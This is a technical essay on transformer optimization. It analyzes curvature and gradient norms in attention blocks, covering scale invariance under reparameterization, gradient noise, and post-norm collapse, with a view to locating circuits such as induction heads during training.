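Language models use cross-entropy loss rather than squared error, which affects the last row of the table. The outer-product Hessian contains M, the second derivatives of the loss with respect to the output. M is constant for squared error, but for cross-entropy it shrinks as the predictions become confident. With two possible tokens, it is proportional to π(1 − π), where π is the predicted probability of the correct token. This factor is 0.25 at π = 0.5 but about 0.01 at π = 0.99. Value curvature could therefore also fall after a transition, on the tokens the model now predicts well.

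The contrast between query-key (QK) and value-output (VO) weights should be more robust than either curve alone. In the one-head example, M multiplies both the logit's curvature and the value's curvature, so it cancels in their ratio, leaving (1 − p)². This factor falls from 0.98 at p = 0.01 to 0.25 at p = 0.5 and 0.0001 at p = 0.99. For a head whose value weights have stopped changing, the ratio of QK to VO curvature would therefore be a better sign of narrowing attention than QK curvature alone. In a real head, the value weights usually change too, which also changes the ratio.

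A transition may also affect only a minority of positions. An induction head helps only where the text repeats something, but a measurement averages over all positions in a batch. If a tenth of the positions behave as in the example, the bump in the average is a tenth as high. Text made of repeated random sequences, like the text used for the prefix-matching score, would give a clearer signal.

### Tests on a GPT-2 block

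Ormaniec and colleagues tested their formulas on a single GPT-2 block with one attention head and an MLP. The task was to add five-digit numbers, written as sequences of 17 tokens, with cross-entropy loss. They varied σ, the standard deviation of the initial embeddings, and measured the Frobenius norm of each Hessian block (the square root of the sum of its squared entries). They repeated each setting 20 times.

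Without layer normalization, the norm of the value block grew as σ² and that of the query block as about σ⁵. These exponents match the powers of X in the first table. The value block contains the mean twice, which gives two factors of X. The functional part of the query block contains the third moment (three factors) and the position's own vector twice, which gives five. The outer-product part of the query block grows as σ⁶, but the full block followed the functional part. This suggests that a Fisher-type estimate would miss the larger part of the query curvature in this untrained network, as it would at small p in the example.

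In a narrower version of the network, 16 entries wide, the query block's entries were about 100 times smaller than the value block's. Ormaniec and colleagues attribute this to embedding entries below 1, which shrink when raised to higher powers. A rough calculation supports this explanation. Their initialization gives embedding entries a typical size of 0.2, or about 0.28 after adding the position embedding. The query block has three more powers of X than the value block, which would make its entries 45 to 125 times smaller. This estimate ignores the weight matrices and the softmax, so the close agreement is partly luck.

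Removing the softmax, so that the head used its raw scores as attention weights, made the entries of the two blocks similar in size, with nearly all of the change in the query block. According to the formulas, without the softmax every outer-product block contains six powers of X and the functional Hessian has no diagonal blocks. The softmax therefore causes much of the difference in size and the negative curvature that can appear within the query block.

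Layer normalization before the attention and MLP parts, which GPT-2 normally has, also narrowed the gap. The norms of both blocks fell as σ grew, with fitted exponents of about −1.2 for the value block and −0.6 for the query block, a difference of 0.6 instead of 3. We would expect this if normalization resets the scale of the vectors before they reach the head. Embedding scale is therefore probably a minor reason for differences between QK and VO curvature in a normalized transformer, and the attention pattern and the weights themselves are the remaining explanations.

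Deeper GPT-2 models without normalization followed the same growth rates in every layer, as long as σ was below 1. Blocks had smaller norms in earlier layers than in later ones, so depth alone can produce a difference at initialization. The value block's functional part was zero only in the top layer, because every other layer has softmaxes above it.

### Two matrices instead of one

A head could use a single matrix W_QK in place of the product W_Q W_Kᵀ and compute the same functions, but its Hessian would lack the paired eigenvalues described above. Dividing the attention logits by a higher temperature flattens the softmax. Raising the temperature by a factor of t divides the term that produces the paired eigenvalues by t and the rest of the QK Hessian by t², so that term makes up a larger share of the Hessian when attention is flat.

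The choice of parameterization also affects how far attention narrows. Vashisht and Ramaswamy (2026), in *Faster Query-Key Learning Sharpens Attention in Self-Attention Models*, trained four versions of a one-layer attention model, with one or two matrices for QK and one or two for VO, to predict the next token from a mixture of informative and uninformative tokens. They show that a product of two matrices, if suitably balanced at the start, trains much like a single matrix whose learning rate increases as the product grows. All four versions reached a loss of 0.001 or less, but the version with two matrices for QK and two for VO, as in a standard transformer, often predicted correctly while paying little attention to the informative tokens.

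To find out why, the researchers held the attention fixed and trained only the value and output (VO) weights. With two VO matrices, the loss was already close to zero when the informative tokens received 20% of the attention, and raising their share above 40% reduced it little further. With a single VO matrix, the loss fell more slowly, and narrowing the attention further kept reducing it. Raising the learning rate of the query and key (QK) weights also narrowed the attention, without making the predictions worse.

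In the one-head example, training may stop moving attention when p is 0.4, where (p(1 − p))² is 0.058, close to its maximum. Under squared error, the QK curvature would rise during such a transition and stay high, though under cross-entropy M could still bring it down. Whether QK curvature should vanish after a transition therefore depends on how concentrated the head's attention becomes, which is easy to check in the attention pattern.

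### The full transformer block

*Closing the Curvature Gap* extends the derivation to a block with attention, an MLP, residual connections and layer normalization, for any twice-differentiable loss. It covers the older design, which normalizes after each addition to the residual stream. The main change for localization is that the curvature of the value weights gains a functional part. Layer normalization divides by the standard deviation of its input, which depends on the value weights, so the output is no longer linear in them. In the single layer, only the query and key weights have a functional part of their own, but in this block they differ from the value weights only in degree.

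The formulas agree with automatic differentiation to within about two parts in ten million. This check covers the normalization and MLP terms but not the second derivatives of the softmax, which the test computed by automatic differentiation on both sides of the comparison. The paper also gives upper bounds on the largest curvature in each attention block, which grow with the sixth power of the input's size for the query and key blocks and the fourth power for the value block. Ormaniec and colleagues measured lower exponents of 5 and 2, respectively.

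A small experiment compared the Hessian before and after training in an image classifier with one transformer block, trained on handwritten digits. The Hessian entries grew during training, and the value block had the largest entries both before and after. This fits the single-layer analysis, but two snapshots can't show whether QK curvature peaked in between. The longer training curves in *The Sharpness Disparity Principle in Transformers for Accelerating Language Model Pre-Training* can't show this either, because they average over all heads and leave out the functional Hessian.

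Ormaniec and colleagues took all their measurements at initialization, but they suggest that the link to attention moments could help explain how the Hessian evolves. Testing this would require measuring the outer-product and functional parts separately for each head, at closely spaced checkpoints, while induction heads form. If the one-head example generalizes, the functional part of a future induction head's QK curvature should be negative at first, and the outer-product part should peak when about half of the head's attention has moved to the right token. A head in the same layer that never becomes an induction head should show neither pattern.

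## Can curvature and gradient size be compared fairly across layers?

Raw curvature and gradient norms can't be compared fairly across parts of a transformer, because both depend on the scale of the weights as well as on what the network computes. Multiplying a head's query matrix by 10 and dividing its key matrix by 10 leaves every prediction unchanged, but it divides the query curvature by 100 and multiplies the key curvature by 100. Several corrections remove part of this dependence on scale. Comparing a block's measurements with its own earlier ones avoids most of the problem, although weight growth during training can bring it back.

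### The rescaling objection

Some researchers have argued that networks generalize better when training ends in a flat region, where the loss curves little. Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, objected that curvature is not a property of the function a network computes. Their argument uses ReLU activations, which keep positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. Doubling the input of a ReLU doubles its output. We can therefore multiply one layer's weights by a positive number c, divide the next layer's by c, and get the same function. Such a change of weights is a reparameterization. It changes the derivatives as follows:

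- The gradients g₁ and g₂ become g₁/c and c·g₂.
- The diagonal blocks H₁₁ and H₂₂ become H₁₁/c² and c²·H₂₂.
- The cross-layer block H₁₂ stays the same.

For any minimum with a nonzero Hessian, a suitable c can make the Hessian's largest eigenvalue and trace as large as we like. Counting the sharp directions doesn't help much either, since Dinh and colleagues show that rescaling a deep, narrow network can enlarge most of the Hessian's nonzero eigenvalues at once.

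The simplest case in attention is a logit equal to q times k, where q and k are single numbers. Suppose the loss is at a minimum and has curvature 1 with respect to the logit. Its curvature is then k² with respect to q and q² with respect to k.

| Quantity | q = 1, k = 1 | q = 10, k = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Logit | 1 | 1 |
| Curvature of q | 1 | 0.01 |
| Curvature of k | 1 | 100 |
| Hessian entry that pairs q with k | 1 | 1 |
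| Trace, and also largest eigenvalue | 2 | 100.01 |
| Product of the two curvatures | 1 | 1 |
| q² times the curvature of q | 1 | 1 |
| k² times the curvature of k | 1 | 1 |

The two settings compute the same function. In the first, the loss is equally curved along the query and the key. In the second, it is 10,000 times as curved along the key as along the query. Away from the minimum, where the loss has slope g with respect to the logit, the gradients are kg for q and qg for k. These are equal in the first setting and differ by a factor of 100 in the second.

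In *Same Function, Different Gradients*, Kim (2026) tested how much this matters in trained transformers. He rescaled the heads of text classifiers by different constants, checked that the predictions stayed the same, and ranked the heads by gradient norm before and after. In the median of 66 tests, only one of the top three heads stayed in the top three. In the most extreme case, he removed the 22 heads with the smallest gradients from two equivalent versions of one classifier. The two lists of removed heads differed in four heads, and the pruned models reached 50.92% and 94.84% accuracy. Kim also proves that rescaling can produce any ranking of heads, provided their gradients aren't zero.

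He chose those rescalings himself, and ordinary training seems to produce milder ones. In eight public text and image models, equalizing the norms of paired matrices required values of c between 0.837 and 1.077. The ratio of two paired curvatures changes by a factor of c⁴, so the imbalance in these models could distort a comparison between query and key curvature by up to a factor of two. These models had finished training, and the same range may not hold in the middle of a transition.

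### Which rescalings a transformer allows

When the attention logit contains no position encodings, rescaling by a single constant is only one of many changes to the query and key weights that preserve the logits. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2026) describes the full set. For any invertible matrix U, replacing W_Q with W_Q Uᵀ and W_K with W_K U⁻¹ leaves the logits unchanged. The value and output matrices can be changed in the same way, using a separate invertible matrix. For nearly all weights, these changes and reordering the heads are the only ones that preserve what an attention layer computes.

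Wang and Wang (2026), in *Complete Characterization of Gauge Symmetries in Transformer Architectures*, counted more than 1.1 million redundant dimensions in a model with 110 million parameters. They also applied these symmetries to GPT-2 models with up to 1.5 billion parameters, and the outputs stayed the same to machine precision.

Most recent language models use rotary position embeddings (RoPE), which rotate pairs of dimensions in each query and key by an angle that depends on position, with a different frequency for each pair. The rotation sits between W_Q and W_K, so the matrix U now cancels only if it commutes with every rotation. Tran and colleagues show that this leaves one nonzero complex number per pair, or one scale and one angle. For a head with 64 dimensions, the number of free parameters falls from 4,096 to 64. The scaling problem remains because each of the 32 pairs still has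 its own c. RoPE doesn't affect the value and output matrices.

Some models also normalize queries and keys before taking their dot product. Gould and Tanaka (2024), in *Continuous-Time Analysis of Adaptive Optimization and Normalization*, point out that the loss then doesn't depend on the scale of W_Q or W_K. Multiplying either matrix by c, with the other held fixed, divides that matrix's gradient by c and its curvature by c². Normalization therefore limits the size of the logits but doesn't make the curvatures comparable.

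In practice this invariance is approximate, because RMSNorm, the usual method, adds a small constant to the denominator (*Large Language Models without QK-Normalization*, 2026). RMSNorm also multiplies each dimension by a learned gain. The formula in *QK-Normed MLA* (2026) implies that the query gains can rise while the key gains fall by the same factor, so a smaller version of the q-k trade remains. The heads of a layer usually share these gains, so this trade can't change how the heads within a layer rank, but rescaling each head's own W_Q still can.

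Normalizing the residual stream allows further rescaling without changing the model's output. If a model normalizes the stream before every layer and has a separate output layer, we can multiply the embeddings and everything that writes to the stream by c, and each normalization will divide by c again. The curvature of the embeddings, the attention output matrices and the last matrix of each MLP then falls by a factor of c², while that of the query, key and value matrices stays the same. We can also multiply the learned scale factors of a normalization step by a constant and divide the matrices that read from it by the same constant, so even the scale factors' first place in the blockwise sharpness ranking depends on the parameterization.

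Whether one MLP matrix can be scaled up and another scaled down without changing the output depends on the MLP's design. GPT-2's activation function, GELU, doesn't double its output when its input doubles, so this can't be done exactly with GPT-2's two MLP matrices. Kim shows that it can be done with two of the three matrices in Llama-style MLPs, separately for each hidden unit.

### Corrections for scale

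The next table applies eight measures to the q-k example. T is the trace of a diagonal block, and N is the number of weights in that block. Where a cell has two values, the first is for q and the second is for k. The Adam row assumes that gradients with respect to the logit have a typical size of 1, and the last row assumes plain gradient descent close to the minimum.

| Measure | Formula | q = 1, k = 1 | q = 10, k = 0.1 |
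|---|---|---|---|
| Average per parameter | T / N | 1, 1 | 0.01, 100 |
| Weight-scaled trace | Σᵢ wᵢ² Hᵢᵢ | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Relative flatness | Σₛ,ₜ (wₛ · wₜ) Tr(Hₛₜ) | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Minimum sharpness of a pair | 2 √(T_Q T_K) | 2 | 2 |
| Rényi sharpness of order 2 | log Σᵢ pᵢ², with pᵢ = λᵢ / Σⱼ λⱼ | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Merged matrix | curvature with respect to W_Q W_Kᵀ | 1 | 1 |
| Adam-preconditioned curvature | diagonal of P^(−1/2) H P^(−1/2) | 1, 1 | 0.1, 10 |
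| Critical sharpness | 2 / η_c | 2 | about 100 |

Dividing by the parameter count corrects for the size of a block but not for the scale of its weights. Each block in the example has one weight, so the division leaves the values unchanged.

The weight-scaled trace measures how the loss curves when each weight changes by a percentage of its own size. Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?*, compute the trace or the largest eigenvalue of the matrix diag(|w|) H diag(|w|). Multiplying a whole weight matrix by a constant doesn't change either number. Cheng and colleagues caution that this doesn't guarantee invariance to other reparameterizations, of which attention has many.

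For instance, if a head's query and key are both (1, 1), the logit is 2. Rotating both by 45 degrees gives (√2, 0) and leaves the logit at 2, but the weight-scaled trace of the query, q₁²k₁² + q₂²k₂², rises from 2 to 4.

Relative flatness, which Petzka and colleagues proposed in 2021, handles this case. In its formula, wₛ is row s of a weight matrix, and Hₛₜ is the block of the Hessian that pairs row s with row t. In the two-dimensional example, relative flatness equals (q₁k₁ + q₂k₂)², which is 4 before and after the rotation.

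If each row of a head's query matrix produces one query dimension, the measure doesn't change under any invertible U, because it corresponds to perturbing the query matrix's input, which doesn't depend on the choice of coordinates inside the head. Hutchinson's method can estimate the measure with the usual amount of computation by using v = WZ, where Z is a square matrix of random signs. For the output matrix, the formula needs columns instead of rows. The measure still omits curvature between different matrices, and it can be negative before training reaches a minimum.

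da Silva, Dangel and Oore (2025), in *Hide & Seek*, propose a more general correction. They treat all weights that compute the same function as one point, and measure how much the loss can rise within a given distance of it. The resulting "geodesic sharpness" correlated with generalization in image and language transformers more strongly than earlier measures. It depends on how one defines distance between functions, though, and more than one definition respects the symmetries.

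Minimum sharpness is the smallest Hessian trace that rescaling can produce. If K layers can be freely rescaled against each other without changing the network's output, their traces change by factors whose product is 1, and the smallest possible sum is K times the K-th root of the product of the traces. A single value for the whole network can't locate a transition, and layers that share a residual stream can't be freely rescaled this way. The query and key matrices of one head can be, which gives a usable score per head, 2√(T_Q T_K), but the score doesn't show which of the two matrices changed. It also requires positive traces, and the query trace can be negative early in training.

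Rényi sharpness divides each of a block's eigenvalues by their sum and measures how concentrated the resulting spectrum is, with values near 0 when one eigenvalue dominates. Dividing by the sum cancels any uniform scale factor, even one that reflects a real change, so the measure can miss a transition that multiplies all of a block's eigenvalues by ten. The formula also doesn't handle negative eigenvalues.

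Merging the query and key matrices into one removes the ambiguity between them, but they can then no longer be measured separately. In GPT-2 small, the merged matrix has 589,824 entries per head, although the head has only 98,304 query and key weights. Much of the merged curvature therefore lies in directions in which the head can't move. For gradients, Kim gives a formula that keeps only the directions in which the head can move and needs only the ordinary gradients of W_Q and W_K. With RoPE there is no single merged matrix, because the product of W_Q and W_K contains a different rotation for every distance between tokens.

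Gradient size has a simpler correction: multiplying the norm of each matrix by the norm of its gradient. Kim found that this score picked the same top three heads in all 66 tests, as did rescaling every pair to equal norms before measuring. But this consistency doesn't guarantee a good choice of heads. After Kim balanced the norms, pruning removed the same heads from both equivalent versions but could still damage accuracy.

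### Why raw curvature still matters to the optimizer

An optimizer updates the actual parameters, so its stability can depend on their scale even when the function they compute stays the same. At q = k = 1, gradient descent is stable for learning rates up to 1, which is 2 divided by the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian. At q = 10 and k = 0.1, the limit is about 0.02. A learning rate of 0.1 therefore makes steady progress at the first setting and diverges at the second. For this reason, *Deep linear networks for regression are implicitly regularized towards flat minima* (2024) calls the largest eigenvalue the most relevant definition of sharpness for studying optimization, while also showing that it can be arbitrarily high when one matrix has a small norm. A measure that is invariant to this rescaling would have the same value at both settings, so it would not reveal the difference in stability.

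For Adam, the relevant curvature is that of P^(−1/2) H P^(−1/2), where P is a diagonal matrix with the typical size of each weight's recent gradients. This preconditioning removes half of the scale dependence. Rescaling q by c divides its curvature by c² but its gradient only by c, so the preconditioned curvature still falls by a factor of c. Dividing by squared gradients instead would cancel this factor completely. Adam moves every weight by roughly the same amount, but a step of 0.01 changes the logit by 0.1 when applied to k and by 0.001 when applied to q. In Kim's tests, Adam's updates also depended on the parameterization, even after he converted its stored averages correctly.

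Kalra and colleagues derive the stability limit for Adam with weight decay. Training becomes unstable when the largest preconditioned eigenvalue exceeds

(2/η − γ) · (1 + β₁) / (1 − β₁),

where η is the learning rate, γ the strength of the weight decay and β₁ the momentum setting. With the common value β₁ = 0.9, the last factor is 19. The largest eigenvalue tends to rise during training until it reaches such a limit and then to hover around it, a state called the edge of stability. Its level at that point reflects the optimizer's settings more than what the network has learned.

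Critical sharpness, their forward-pass estimate of curvature along the optimizer's update, inherits this dependence on coordinates. Let Δ be the update direction and g the gradient. To second order, the loss starts to rise at a step size of 2/λ, with

λ = ΔᵀHΔ / Δᵀg.

For plain gradient descent, this is an average of the Hessian's eigenvalues, each weighted by how much of the gradient lies along its eigenvector. It can therefore jump when the gradient turns toward a sharp direction, even if the curvature barely changes. In small image classifiers trained on the full dataset at every step, the largest eigenvalue rose gradually, while critical sharpness stayed almost constant and then increased abruptly. Someone looking for transitions could easily mistake this kind of jump for a transition.

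One could apply the same procedure to each block separately by moving only that block's weights. The resulting number for each block would still depend on scale and would leave out interactions between blocks.

### Following one block through training

If the scale of one head's query matrix differs from that of another's by a constant factor c, its curvature readings at every checkpoint are off by a factor of c². This factor cancels when we divide later readings by earlier ones, but not when we rank the two heads at a single checkpoint. Statements such as "the curvature of this head doubled" are therefore safer than "this head has the highest curvature".

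This reasoning holds only if c stays constant, which plain gradient descent nearly guarantees. *Directions That Don't Drift* (2026) proves that the gradient has no component along a direction in which a symmetry leaves the loss unchanged. It follows that, for a query-key pair, gradient descent with very small steps conserves ‖W_Q‖² − ‖W_K‖². In the example, q² − k² is 0 in one setting and 99.99 in the other, so such training can't move from one to the other.

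In real training, the difference between the two norms does not stay fixed, because Adam's updates are not parallel to the gradient and weight decay slowly shrinks the difference. As the norms of paired matrices become more equal, the curvature with respect to one matrix rises and the curvature with respect to the other falls, with no change in what the head computes. This drift is gradual, so it resembles a transition mainly when checkpoints are far apart.

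Weights followed by normalization are a bigger risk. The loss doesn't depend on their norm, so the gradient is perpendicular to the weights, and by Pythagoras a plain gradient step gives

‖w − ηg‖² = ‖w‖² + η²‖g‖².

Without weight decay, the norm can only grow. If it grows by 40%, the curvature of the matrix falls by about half and its gradient norm by 29%, even if the network computes exactly what it did before. The norm grows fastest when the learning rate and gradients are large, as both can be while induction heads form. In the small models of Olsson and colleagues, the learning rate peaked during the transition, and a steep fall in the loss means large gradients. Weight growth can therefore sharply reduce a matrix's curvature during the transition even if that matrix plays no part in it.

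Logging the norm of every matrix at each checkpoint takes little compute and helps detect curvature changes caused by weight growth. Multiplying a matrix's curvature by its squared norm cancels the effect of growth, leaving a value that reflects the direction of the weights and the rest of the network. *The Gradient Difference Induced by Detaching the Denominator in QK Normalization* (2026) describes this separation of norm and angle as established practice for scale-invariant weights. If a head's raw curvature halves during a transition but its norm-corrected curvature stays flat, the head's weights grew, and the drop in raw curvature is not evidence that the transition occurred in that head.

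## What do gradient norms measured layer by layer show?

A layer's gradient norm is the square root of the sum of its squared gradient entries, and recording it during training takes almost no extra computation. It has clearly shown one kind of transition, the collapse of deep transformers that normalize the residual stream after each addition. Even there, gradients fell most in early layers, although later layers caused the fall. A circuit forming in a few heads would change the norm far less, and sampling noise could easily hide the change.

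### How a layer's gradient forms

Suppose a matrix W receives the vector xₜ at position t and outputs Wxₜ. Its gradient is

∂L/∂W = Σₜ δₜ xₜᵀ,

where δₜ is the derivative of the loss with respect to the output at position t. Training software computes this backward signal from the last layer down to the first. For a single position, the gradient norm is the length of δ times the length of x. Over many positions, the terms can partly cancel.

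The input x depends on earlier layers and the backward signal δ depends on later ones, so a layer's gradient can change even if nothing in that layer has changed. Normalization keeps the length of x roughly constant for the query, key, value and first MLP matrices. Large differences in these matrices' gradient norms between layers therefore come mostly from δ or from cancellation.

Where a model normalizes the stream determines how this signal travels. Most current models are pre-norm, meaning they normalize a copy of the stream before each attention or MLP part and add the part's output to the unnormalized stream. The backward signal then passes through each addition unchanged, and the part adds its own contribution. The original transformer was post-norm, meaning it normalized the stream after each addition. The whole backward signal then passes through every normalization step, which divides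 it by the size of the vector being normalized and removes the component along that vector.

These factors multiply. A 48-layer post-norm model has 96 attention and MLP parts, and if each shrinks the signal by 10%, only about 0.004% of it reaches the first layer. The unchanged path in pre-norm models helps prevent this, but Emadi (2026), in *Exact Attention Sensitivity and the Geometry of Transformer Stability*, points out that this path doesn't guarantee a large gradient, because other contributions can cancel the one it carries. For example, if successive layers alternately multiply a signal by 1.5 and 0.5, less than 1% remains after 36 layers.

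Emadi's measurements on GPT-2-style models with 774 million parameters and 36 layers show the usual gradient profiles for pre-norm and post-norm models. In a pre-norm model, the gradient norm was 0.15 in the first layer and between 0.02 and 0.06 in the rest. In a post-norm model that trained successfully, it averaged 0.023 over the first 30 layers and rose to between 0.14 and 0.20 in the last layers. Ranking layers by gradient norm would therefore put the post-norm model's last layers first, even if no transition was occurring there.

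### Uneven gradients and uneven curvature

*Gradient Heterogeneity Complements Hessian Heterogeneity in Transformer Optimization* measures this unevenness with the Gini coefficient, after dividing each weight matrix's gradient norm by the square root of its number of weights. The coefficient is 0 when all matrices have equal norms and close to 1 when one matrix has nearly all of the total. RoBERTa, a post-norm text model, scored 0.93 to 0.95 across seven tasks. The image transformer ViT-base scored 0.54 to 0.60, and the convolutional network ResNet18 scored 0.41 to 0.43. On one task, RoBERTa's last layer had 39% of the total and its first layer had 2%.

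These models differ in more than normalization, so a second experiment changed only its placement. After 1,000 training steps from scratch, RoBERTa scored 0.867 for gradient unevenness without normalization, 0.880 with pre-norm and 0.941 with post-norm. Post-norm makes the gradients more uneven, but most of the unevenness is present without any normalization. The order was the same on a second task, but the gaps were about the same size as the variation between runs.

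In pretrained RoBERTa, blocks with large gradients also tended to have a large top Hessian eigenvalue. Near a minimum where the Hessian is approximately block-diagonal, a block's gradient is roughly its part of the Hessian times its displacement from the minimum, so sharply curved blocks can have larger gradients. This argument doesn't apply to the formation of induction heads, which happens far from any minimum. Weight scale could also produce part of the correlation, because it affects both gradients and curvature.

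The correlation does not always hold, either. The paper averages the blocks' largest eigenvalues, weighted either by squared gradient or by number of parameters. For pretrained RoBERTa on the same task, the gradient-weighted average was 52.6 and the parameter-weighted average was 2.28, as we would expect if large gradients and high curvature go together. For pretrained ViT-base, the gradient-weighted average was lower on both datasets (4.45 against 7.25, and 3.66 against 5.29). Gradient norms are therefore an unreliable substitute for block curvature. Most of these measurements come from fine-tuning, and none tracks the norms through a transition.

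### How much of the norm is noise

Training computes the gradient on a small random batch, which adds noise to the true gradient over all the data. *On the SDEs and Scaling Rules for Adaptive Gradient Algorithms* (2022) sets out the standard result that, for B independent examples, the typical size of this noise falls as 1/√B. The expected squared norm is then

E‖ĝ‖² = ‖g‖² + V/B,

where ĝ is the batch gradient, g the true gradient and V the variance of single-example gradients, summed over all weights. *On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2021) derives a correction for batches drawn without repetition from N examples, which multiplies the noise term by (N − B)/(N − 1). In language-model pretraining, N is so large that this factor is almost 1.

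Suppose a layer's true gradient has a squared norm of 0.01 and its per-example gradients have a total variance of 10. With 100 examples per batch, the expected squared norm is 0.01 + 0.1 = 0.11, of which 91% is noise. The table shows the effect of larger batches.

| Batch size | Noise share of squared norm | Measured norm (true value 0.10) | Rise in measured norm if the true gradient doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
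| 100 | 91% | 0.33 | 13% |
| 1,000 | 50% | 0.14 | 58% |
| 9,000 | 10% | 0.11 | 92% |

The variance can also change during training. If it doubled while the true gradient stayed the same, the norm measured with 100 examples would rise by 38%, three times as much as it would if the true gradient doubled instead.

Gradients from real batches can be this noisy. *Gradient Heterogeneity Complements Hessian Heterogeneity in Transformer Optimization* also compares the signs of batch gradients with those of the full-dataset gradient, giving larger entries more weight. For ViT-base on aircraft photographs with batches of 32, the signs disagreed 48% of the time, close to the 50% expected from random signs. For RoBERTa with batches of 8, they disagreed 43% of the time on one task but only 15% on another.

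We can reduce this noise by averaging the gradients of many batches, with the weights held fixed, before taking the norm. Averaging the norms instead doesn't remove it, because every squared norm contains the same expected V/B. We can also take the dot product of gradients from two independent batches, which has an expected value of exactly ‖g‖² because the two noise vectors are unrelated. In the example, if the noise were spread evenly over 10,000 directions, a single product from two batches of 100 would have a standard deviation of about 0.001, a tenth of ‖g‖². Noise concentrated in fewer directions would require more pairs for the same precision.

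Measuring the gradient of a single head takes more data than measuring that of the whole layer. Suppose the layer's gradient variance is divided equally among 12 heads, and the head of interest has 1% of the layer's squared true gradient norm. Reducing the noise to 10% of that head's squared norm would then take 75,000 examples, or 750 batches of 100, at every checkpoint. The number of examples required is inversely proportional to the square of the head's true gradient norm. Text with many repeats would strengthen an induction head's signal, but the measured gradient would no longer match the one on the training data.

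The content of a batch can also make gradients jump. Emadi trained all models on the same data in the same order, and the gradient norm of the whole model jumped at some of the same updates in both pre-norm and post-norm runs. We therefore need a comparison run with the same data order before we can link a jump in one layer's gradient to a transition.

### A collapse that layer gradients reveal

In *Why Post-Norm Transformers Collapse*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) trained a 48-layer post-norm language model with 180 million parameters. When the peak learning rate was 0.0008, the loss rose sharply near step 2,644 and the last layer's vectors became nearly identical at all positions, so the model could no longer distinguish between contexts. Between steps 2,640 and 2,650, gradient norms in the early layers fell by orders of magnitude, while those in later layers changed much less.

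Wang and colleagues' explanation is that, at initialization, each position attends almost equally to all the positions before it, and this averaging makes the vectors more alike from layer to layer. When they subtracted the uniform part of the attention from an untrained model, most of the increase in similarity disappeared. Pre-norm models show the same effect more weakly, because their residual stream grows with depth and each layer's attention changes it proportionally less.

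The second stage explains why training doesn't repair the damage:

1. The backward signal is perpendicular to the vector that a normalization step rescales. Once all positions are identical, a plain gradient step on the attention or MLP output matrix therefore makes this vector longer.
2. Normalization divides the backward signal by the size of this vector, so less of the signal passes through.
3. The attention and MLP parts can amplify the signal and offset this loss. Their amplification increased near the transition but stayed below 2.5, and in most measured layers the combined factor fell below 1.
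4. These factors multiply on the way down, which leaves the early layers with almost no gradient to make the positions different again.

The gradient formula shows why collapsed layers also stop learning. If every position has the same input x, the gradient is (Σₜ δₜ)xᵀ. When the model predicts each token in proportion to its frequency in the text, the errors δₜ sum to zero, so the gradient is zero even though most individual predictions are poor. After the collapse, the training loss did stay close to the value for predicting token frequencies alone.

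Sampling noise can't explain such a large drop. The expected squared norm can't fall below the noise term V/B, so the norm can drop this far only if single-example gradients shrink too. They shrink here because the weakened backward signal affects every example.

The timing evidence is strong. A second run collapsed near step 1,979 with the same changes in the backward signal, and runs with three higher learning rates also collapsed. With a learning rate of 0.0006, the model trained for 40,000 steps without collapsing, and the same measurements stayed stable. The gradients clearly changed most in the early layers.

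The early layers lost their gradients because of normalization steps above them, so the layer with the smallest gradient isn't necessarily where the signal disappears. To find that point, we have to compare the gradient's size just before and just after each part of the network, as Wang and colleagues did. Their comparison explains why the network stays collapsed but not what started the collapse, and they leave open why the loss and the similarity rose at that particular step.

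### Training that stalls

Emadi's other post-norm runs show a similar gradient profile. Two of the three stopped improving after about 250 of 2,000 updates, at a loss near 7.67. The third reached 4.98, and the pre-norm runs reached about 4.51. At the last checkpoint, the stalled models had a gradient norm of at most 0.000007 in each of the first 34 layers and 0.04 in the last layer.

Adam normally compensates for small gradients, but these were probably too small for it to do so fully. Each layer has about 20 million weights, so a norm of 0.000007 corresponds to about 1.6 × 10⁻⁹ per weight. Adam divides each weight's gradient by its typical size plus a small constant, which was 10⁻⁸ in these runs. By my calculation, a weight with a typical gradient would move at about a seventh of its normal speed.

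The stalled models may have collapsed as Wang and colleagues describe. Their loss was below 10.8, the value for choosing uniformly among the 50,257 possible tokens, so they had learned something, perhaps only token frequencies. Their attention was still almost uniform. But Emadi did not measure how similar the positions were, and calls the gradient profiles descriptive. A profile from the end of a plateau can't show whether the gradients vanished before or after the loss stopped falling.

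### Why a forming circuit is harder to see

Both cases are training failures in deep post-norm models, where the backward signal fades over dozens of layers on every example. An induction circuit, by contrast, can form in two layers of a pre-norm model that is training well. It involves a few heads and helps only where the text contains repeats, so there is no reason to expect its effect on the gradient to multiply with depth.

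As the head in the one-head example moves its attention to the right token, the gradient of the attention logit has magnitude p(1 − p)², where p is the attention on that token. The magnitude rises from 0.01 at p = 0.01 to a peak of 0.15 at p = 1/3, then falls to 0.0001 at p = 0.99. As with QK curvature, a small value can therefore occur either early or late in the shift, and widely spaced checkpoints could miss the peak.

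The peak could also be too small to see in a whole layer. In the layer from the noise example, suppose one head's squared gradient rises from almost zero to 0.001. With 100 examples per batch, the layer's measured norm increases by only about 0.5%. The head has a twelfth of the layer's variance, so its own measured norm increases by about 6%. Head-level gradients are therefore much more promising than layer-level ones, if each measurement uses enough examples.

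Even a noise-free peak may not identify a single location. In the two-weight example, the two gradients stay equal as they grow and shrink, so comparing them doesn't single out either layer.

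## What does curvature within single layers miss about circuits that span layers?

When layers lower the loss only by changing together, curvature within single layers misses their interaction. This interaction appears in the cross-layer blocks of the Hessian, as in the two-weight example. These blocks can be large in trained networks, but the studies that measured them did not follow an induction circuit as it formed.

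### Three weights that are useful only together

We can extend the two-weight example to a circuit with three parts. Let a be the strength with which a previous-token head passes on the preceding token, b the strength of the match between an induction head's query and key, and c the strength with which the induction head copies. The output is abc and the target is 1, so

L = ½(1 − abc)².

The Hessian's diagonal entry for a is b²c², and the entry that pairs a with b is −c(1 − 2abc). The other entries follow the same pattern. The table shows what happens if the three weights stay equal as they grow.

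| Each weight | Loss | Each diagonal entry | Each off-diagonal entry | Eigenvalue when all three rise together | Other two eigenvalues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.499 | 0.0001 | −0.0998 | −0.1995 | 0.0999 |
| 0.5 | 0.383 | 0.0625 | −0.375 | −0.6875 | 0.4375 |
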